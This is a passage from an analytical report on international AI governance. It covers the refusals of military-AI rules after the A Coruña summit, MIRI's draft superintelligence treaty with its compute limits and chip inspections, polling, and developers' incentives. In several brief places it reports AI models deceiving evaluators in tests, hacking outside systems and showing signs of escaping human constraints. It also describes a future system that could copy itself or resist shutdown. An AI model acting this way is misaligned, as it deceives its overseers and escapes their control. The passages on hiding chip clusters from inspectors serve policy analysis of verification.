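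The same people sometimes make both broad and narrow demands. Blanchard and a colleague found that governments were weighing many combinations of scope and legal force, a range that the public argument over a treaty hides. He admits that more openness about these positions might show governments that they agree on more than they thought, or that their priorities differ too much for a common plan.

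### Modest rules after the refusals of 2026

Creutz advises approaching great powers through political commitments. The American signatures of 2023 and 2024 and the Lima statement support this advice. The A Coruña text was also a political commitment, but neither superpower would sign it, which is evidence against the advice.

Several things besides the text may have changed. RSIS mentions worsening US-Chinese relations, the war in Ukraine, and American quarrels with Europe over Greenland and regulating technology companies. The summit also took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum. RSIS rejects the idea that governments had simply moved their efforts to the General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

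The clearest change was in the American position. The Biden administration wrote the 2023 declaration and endorsed both earlier summit texts, while the Trump administration has promised dominance in military AI and treats international oversight as a threat to it. American landmine policy has also swung back and forth between administrations. A future president could endorse the A Coruña text that the Trump administration declined, and a later one could abandon it. China's refusals are harder to attribute to a change of government, since Xi was in power at all three summits.

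The refusals count against the fourth premise more strongly than the rejection of the nuclear ban does. A state may feel real shame about its warheads and still keep them for their military value. But refusing to endorse testing, training and clear chains of command brings little military benefit, so a state that refuses must either expect very little disgrace or greatly fear the precedent. The A Coruña refusals drew little public criticism, which suggests that the states expected little disgrace.

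The United States and China now decline to sign even modest rules, which also weakens the practical case against asking for a broad ban. Critics say that an ambitious demand loses campaigners the modest rules they could otherwise have had. Campaigners did have such rules to lose in 2023, when both governments were willing to sign something, but they have less to lose now. Refusing modest rules doesn't make the military powers any more likely to obey a ban, however, so a campaigner who switches to the broader demand still has to show what it would achieve without them.

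Hiebert wants the middle powers that signed at A Coruña to go ahead with a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Horowitz, whom he quotes, fears that such negotiations will become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". The signatories, which include Britain, France, Türkiye and Ukraine, could reduce that danger by applying the code to their own forces. For instance, if their armies recorded who approved each attack, they could show whether human control slows them down as much as its opponents claim. RSIS likewise suggests that any future summit should spend less time on documents and more on putting limits into practice, but nobody at the A Coruña meeting announced another one.

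## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

Campaigners against superintelligence want a ban that is broader than any existing rule on military AI and that covers something nobody has built yet. Companies are approaching superintelligence by improving products that people use every day. Stigma can work on those companies only if outsiders can tell when one of them is breaking the ban.

### One sentence and two conditions

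The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that development will proceed "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

The scientific consensus has to come before anyone builds the system, so a company's assurance that it can control the system would not be enough. Public buy-in is a separate condition, because voters could reject a superintelligence that experts considered safe, perhaps because it would leave them without work or give its owners too much power. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which public has to agree, or who would decide that both conditions had been met.

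Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. That reading makes the statement easier to support, but it also lets developers endorse it without stopping their work. A company can agree that superintelligence must be safe and present its own research as the way to make it safe, much as nuclear-armed states share the world's "deep concern" about nuclear war while keeping their weapons.

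The statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, not using it. A ban on use works only if whoever has the technology can choose not to use it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, not an agent, because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects superintelligence to be able to do all three.

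There is also a practical reason to stop development, since a trained model is harder to control. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Abilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models.

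### The draft agreement, article by article

The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published an early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworked it as an agreement led by the United States and China.

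Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try to, and requires them to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so anyone who exceeds the agreement's training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

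The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, known as FLOP:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors may monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already existed when the agreement began, further training is illegal above 10²³.

Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and both must consent to every decision. A technical body runs the inspections, and its director can change the limits for thirty days in an emergency. Article IV requires anyone planning a training run in the monitored range to show inspectors the code and data and to use only training methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve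 the run in writing. The technical body can exempt some projects, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, members must move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities declared to the technical body. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making them. In the declared facilities, inspectors use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that the chips are running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. If the inspectors can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

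Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. The book's version is stricter and covers any improvement in the efficiency of leading models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. To enforce the restrictions, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

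Article X offers whistleblowers asylum and lets members request inspections of suspicious sites, which the host country must open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence agencies to watch the other. In the book's version, a majority of a fifteen-member council can approve an inspection. Article XI gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself, after which the council can call for sanctions.

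The agreement is harshest on states that stay out. Members may not normally sell these states AI chips or chipmaking machines. If there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows members to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage its data centres or destroy them by military force.

The remaining articles keep the agreement up to date and make it hard to leave. The technical body tests new models to see whether the limits are still low enough (Article XIII), and the United States and China can amend the text for everyone (Article XIV). A country can withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment (Article XV).

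The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work. Their conditions do not include public buy-in, the other condition in the Future of Life Institute's statement.

### A training run at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company that wants to build superintelligence, has 1,000 H100s in a country that has joined the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the cluster performs about 10¹⁸.

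The cluster has far more than 16 chips, so it has to be in a declared facility. A run would pass 10²² operations in just under three hours, so Larkfield needs approval before it starts. After ten days the run would have used about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which is still legal. It would reach 10²⁴ during the twelfth day, and from then on Larkfield would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model could do.

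With only 16 chips, Larkfield could train a model without telling anyone. It would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The drafters chose the chip threshold and the compute limit so that a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to break the ban.

### Banning a quantity in place of an ability

A nuclear warhead is recognisable before anyone sets it off, but superintelligence is a level of ability, and people may learn that a system has reached it only after they have built the system. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they chose computing power as "an available proxy". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a limit on computing power before their draft did.

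Computing power is a reasonable proxy because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models, and because large runs need expensive chips that only a few companies can make. But there is no obvious amount at which training becomes dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements and finds bans starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

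MIRI's limit is at the strict end. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), and it regulates those models without banning them.

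A low limit on training computation is safer if nobody knows where the danger begins, but it makes stigma harder to create. The public may be horrified by a machine that could wipe out humanity, but few people will feel that way about an ordinary chatbot whose training exceeded the limit. Definitions of autonomous weapons that cover a ship's missile defence gun have the same problem.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a precedent for numerical limits that Scher and colleagues cite. The figure mattered because both governments had accepted it; a test of 160 kilotons was hardly more shameful than one of 140. A computing limit could work the same way between governments that had agreed to it, but it would be much less useful for shaming a company whose government had not.

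### How quickly the limit goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write the draft agreement, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today is just short of dangerous. An equally capable model would need only 10²² operations after a little over four years at the slower rate, or after less than fourteen months at the faster one. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that many operations in a week.

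Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power about sevenfold by itself. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although research is much harder to inspect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives some reason to think a cap would hold for longer. It cites evidence that better algorithms have so far helped mostly with very large training runs. If that stays true, models would eventually stop improving under a fixed cap, even if researchers kept inventing new methods. But researchers who could not use large runs would have more reason to find methods that suit small ones, as some university laboratories already do.

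Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting the model work longer on each problem, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used in the original training. MIRI's draft has a separate limit for fine-tuning older models, but letting a model work longer is not training, and it is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls between about 3-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level.

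The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to help create superintelligence. Models have since become considerably more capable. If some can now do a large part of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to check what people use them for, even on small clusters, and Barnett thinks that could be prohibitively difficult.

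### What inspectors could find

Computing power is easier to verify than a drone's autonomy, at least when much of it is in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory studied verification because they want such agreements to be enforceable. They conclude that inspectors could probably track new chips and chips in declared facilities, but might not find hidden ones.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips have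 no traceable owner.

A government that hid Larkfield's cluster of 1,000 chips, too few for a satellite to pick out reliably, could break the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days. That run would probably produce a model no more dangerous than those already on sale in 2025. If the danger starts at 10²⁷, the same cluster would need more than thirty years to reach it. Until someone knows how much computing power a dangerous run needs, nobody can say whether inspectors would catch one in time.

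Even a pause that everyone obeys becomes more fragile as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need twelve months to catch up by cheating. After two years it would need fewer than six, leaving its rival less time to respond. In the model, each side finds the agreement worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on invented values and are not forecasts. MIRI's draft partly addresses the problem by letting the Executive Council cap chip production.

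### Closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

| | Nuclear ban treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have the forbidden thing | Nobody | Five recognised powers | Nobody |
| Role of the leading holders | They boycotted it | They helped to create it | They run it |
| Inspections | No system of its own | International Atomic Energy Agency | A technical body and two intelligence services |
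| Related peaceful technology | Allowed | Allowed under inspection | Allowed under inspection |
| Pressure on states outside | Mainly disapproval | Limits on nuclear supplies | No chips, then sanctions and possibly force |

The draft agreement is much closer to the NPT than to the nuclear ban treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled its preamble and first article on the NPT, and it offers a similar bargain, in which members accept inspections and keep the peaceful benefits of the technology. The United States and China get a privileged position, as the five nuclear powers did under the NPT, but their privilege is control over enforcement. They have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, and in that respect the draft resembles the nuclear ban treaty, which also exempts nobody.

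The Future of Life Institute's statement has more in common with the nuclear ban treaty. It is a short prohibition that people can support without working out how to inspect anything, and it puts moral pressure on developers who have not agreed to it. But the nuclear ban is meant to be permanent, while the statement's signatories would accept superintelligence once their two conditions were met.

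Scher and colleagues also explain why their draft goes further than the NPT. Most people credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built the bomb outside it or after leaving it. The world has so far survived those failures, but MIRI believes it would not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence. Its draft therefore threatens outsiders with force, while supporters of the nuclear ban rely on shame.

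## Whether a superintelligence ban could work without the leading developers

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China to run the ban. If both refused, willing states could still conclude a treaty among themselves and hope that stigma would pressure the developers to stop. For this to work, most states would have to condemn the development of superintelligence, and the developers would have to care more about their loss of standing than about what they expected to gain. This would have to happen before anyone finished building a superintelligence.

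### Many legislators but no major government

The Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a superintelligence ban has unusually varied signatories. They include Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

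By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had written a superintelligence ban into bills (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The ban extends to systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Models have already deceived evaluators in controlled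 tests, so that clause, read strictly, could cover products now on sale.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the bill. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

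Chinese state publications have described the same danger without asking for a ban. A commentary in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent its "reckless development" in the absence of rules. In November, Qing Yuan went further in an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, writing that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also argues that each country should choose how to govern AI and that cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy.

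This falls far short of a large majority of states condemning superintelligence in law. Such a majority may be harder to assemble than the one against nuclear weapons, because most governments that joined the nuclear ban had no plans for a bomb, but nearly every government wants AI. Qing Yuan, citing the World Bank, complains that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. A government that already feels left behind may suspect that a ban would keep it behind, unless the treaty also gave it access to safer AI.

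### What American voters choose

American polls show wide support for some kind of prohibition, but the level of support depends heavily on the alternative offered. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal shortly before it was introduced. The other results in the table come from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

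| Pollster | What voters considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Pausing advanced AI for now and permanently prohibiting superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% for standards, 21% for the ban |
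| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |

These results conflict less than they seem. The ban that lost to safety standards would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including many far short of superintelligence. The 82 percent agreed with something much closer to the Future of Life Institute's statement. But the Data for Progress question offered no third option, so some of the 68 percent might have preferred mandatory standards. Transformer reports that only 30 percent of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, which suggests that a permanent ban has fewer firm supporters than a conditional one.

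All of these respondents were American, and the results are weak evidence of what they would want if China kept developing superintelligence. When Gallup asked Americans to suppose that other countries had built autonomous weapons first, many opponents of these weapons changed their minds. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could do the same if China did not stop.

### Developers who share the fear

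The people building advanced AI agree with much of what the campaign says about it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, responded favourably. Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

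*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also gives some evidence that companies respond to reputation. Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and has reason to think well of it. But if he is right, disapproval from a fairly small number of engineers can change what a large company does.

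A company can adopt the practices that spread this way and keep building more powerful models. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, so technical evidence may influence the company more than disgrace would.

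A developer's warnings can also serve its interests. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes the warnings seriously but does not want them to be used as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

The American government is making the word "superintelligence" respectable. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the term officially covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, campaigners can no longer use it to single out what they want people to condemn. But Trump's own view is not settled. In November he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed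 on "joint guardrails".

### What stopping would cost

Leading developers would give up an enormous amount of money by accepting a ban. Basu reports that Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors still bought the shares.

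An uncontrolled superintelligence would also kill the people who built it, whereas countries build nuclear weapons to threaten others. This risk makes superintelligence less attractive to its developers, but how much less depends on what their rivals do.

A company director might put the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent if every developer continues, 11 percent if only her company stops, and close to zero if they all stop. If she stopped alone, she would lose her business and lower the risk by one percentage point, whereas an agreement that stopped everyone would remove nearly all of it. The shared danger therefore gives the leading developers a strong reason to accept a ban together, but only a weak reason for any one of them to obey a ban that the others ignore.

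Anthropic's conduct fits this reasoning. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so he would accept a delay four to six times as long if it also applied to competitors. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling that delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese models.

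Short delays may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a delay of a few weeks is very different from giving up superintelligence.

### Control over chips

Members of the nuclear ban treaty control almost nothing that nuclear-armed states need for their weapons. Members of a superintelligence ban could have more leverage, because several countries without a leading AI developer are essential to making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment.

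If these suppliers refused to serve anyone who was trying to build superintelligence, developers would suffer whether or not they felt ashamed.

The main foreign suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines all depend on American protection. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty. Taiwan relies on American arms and does not belong to the United Nations. These governments seem unlikely to stop supplying American companies against Washington's wishes, especially as American firms make parts for the chipmaking machines. Even if they did, developers would still have the chips they already own.

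China has its own reason to be suspicious, because the United States and its allies already restrict chip sales to it. Amodei wants Washington to keep those restrictions while negotiating with Beijing on safety. Qing Yuan condemns unilateral export controls for splitting the industry and eroding trust. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries. A chip embargo against Chinese developers would therefore be popular in the United States, but Beijing would probably see it as part of the rivalry unless it applied equally to American companies.

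### When one developer carries on

A landmine ban helps wherever states obey it. Clearing Mozambique's minefields makes its farmers safer even if Russia keeps laying mines in Ukraine. But a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, including people in countries that had banned it.

A ban that one developer ignores could still reduce the risk. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance a year of building a superintelligence that escapes control. The chance that at least one does so in the first year is about 41 percent. If four stop, that chance falls to 10 percent, and the cumulative chance takes five years to reach 41 percent.

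The ban would have delayed superintelligence by four years. Researchers could use that time to make AI safer, or governments could use it to persuade the last developer to join. But the calculation assumes that the remaining developer goes on as before. With no competitors close behind, it might take more care, or it might speed up by hiring the engineers and buying the chips that the others no longer needed.

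The defector could be American or Chinese. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Shaming American companies into stopping would do little to stop Zhipu or Tencent.

### Fast technology and slow law

ICAN won a treaty ten years after its founding, and the landmine campaign won one after about five. If the campaign against superintelligence is dated from the statement of October 2025, it would have a treaty in 2030 at the landmine campaign's pace and in 2035 at ICAN's. Even then, stigma would only be starting to put pressure on states and companies outside the treaty, and the nuclear ban has not led any nuclear-armed state to disarm in nine years.

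Some developers expect to need much less time. Amodei wrote earlier in 2026 that AI able to build its own successor without help might be only one or two years away. Coxon said many of his colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These forecasts come from people who work at the companies, and they may be wrong. The argument from stigma is stronger the longer development takes beyond what they predict.

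People on both sides of the rivalry admit that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Qing Yuan also observes that negotiating a single global technical standard often takes years.

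The campaign also has no victims who could help it move faster, because superintelligence does not exist. Sanders warns of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and campaigners can point to current models that have hacked into outside computer systems. Those incidents put pressure on the White House, which responded with a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding". A serious accident might produce a stronger response, but campaigners cannot plan on a survivable accident that is bad enough to change minds.

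### Britain first

In his RUSI commentary, Des Browne proposes that Britain start without the superpowers by prohibiting the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to do this because it hosted the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and was the first country to set up a government institute to study the risks. That institute can test companies' models only if the companies agree, so he argues it cannot protect the country by itself.

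A British ban would affect at least one leading developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain would therefore be giving up more than most of the governments that wrote the nuclear ban, since those governments had no nuclear weapons. Parliament would also have to write definitions and inspection rules that other countries could copy.

If Britain banned superintelligence research, Google could move that work to California. Casar says some people, including some in the technology industry, already object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is stronger against a British ban, which could drive out Britain's own researchers without slowing anyone else much.

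Browne argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so in principle every government should be able to agree to a ban. His conclusion follows if governments share his belief that nobody could control superintelligence. Amodei thinks careful developers can build powerful AI safely, and Trump talks about it as a prize. Both could accept that an uncontrollable machine is in nobody's interest and still want to build one they expect to control. A British-led coalition would have to win the technical argument about control as well as the moral one.

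A superintelligence ban without the leading developers would also need many members before other states felt much pressure, and Browne has not yet persuaded his own country. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink estimate that new norms begin to spread quickly once about a third of all states, including some influential ones, have adopted them. That would be about 64 countries.

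### Would stigma drive the work into secrecy?

Much of what the public knows about the danger of superintelligence comes from AI companies and their staff. If trying to build it became disgraceful, the companies would have good reason to stop talking about the danger. Browne thinks this has begun, writing that chief executives who used to acknowledge the risk of extinction now "prefer to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". The evidence is mixed, since Amodei published two long essays about the risks in the autumn of 2026. But a company can discuss risks openly and still keep quiet about what its unreleased models can do.

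A company could not easily hide the largest data centres, but it could say it was using them to train an ordinary commercial model. A government could hide more by moving the work into a classified programme, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Researchers in that programme would risk prison if they spoke as openly as Coxon did.

Stigma may also drive worried researchers out of AI companies, leaving fewer people inside who would notice a dangerous project and report it. Coxon has left Anthropic, and Alex Turner, who shares his fears, left Google DeepMind in June. Campaigners could reduce this problem by asking for whistleblower protections along with the ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans supported such protections.

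### Licences and conditional pauses

A licensing system would let developers continue if they met a regulator's conditions. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Amodei's proposals for American law include audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

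Companies are more likely to accept licensing rules than a ban because they could keep selling products. The rules could also give outsiders the information they would need to enforce a ban later. But a regulator would have to recognise that a system is dangerous in time to refuse it a licence, and a licence for one model might make the company's next, more dangerous model look respectable.

A conditional pause bars developers from continuing until they have shown that they can do so safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A pause would require him to make that argument to someone who could refuse permission. A company that is confident in its methods also has less reason to object to a conditional pause than to a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's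 prohibition is conditional in this way, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently.

All of these rules still depend on the developers' home governments, with one partial exception. A country without leading developers could bar foreign companies from selling their models there unless they accepted audits and limits on training. That would put more pressure on an American company than a ban on developing superintelligence in a country where it does no research. But the company could still build a superintelligence for its own use without selling it.
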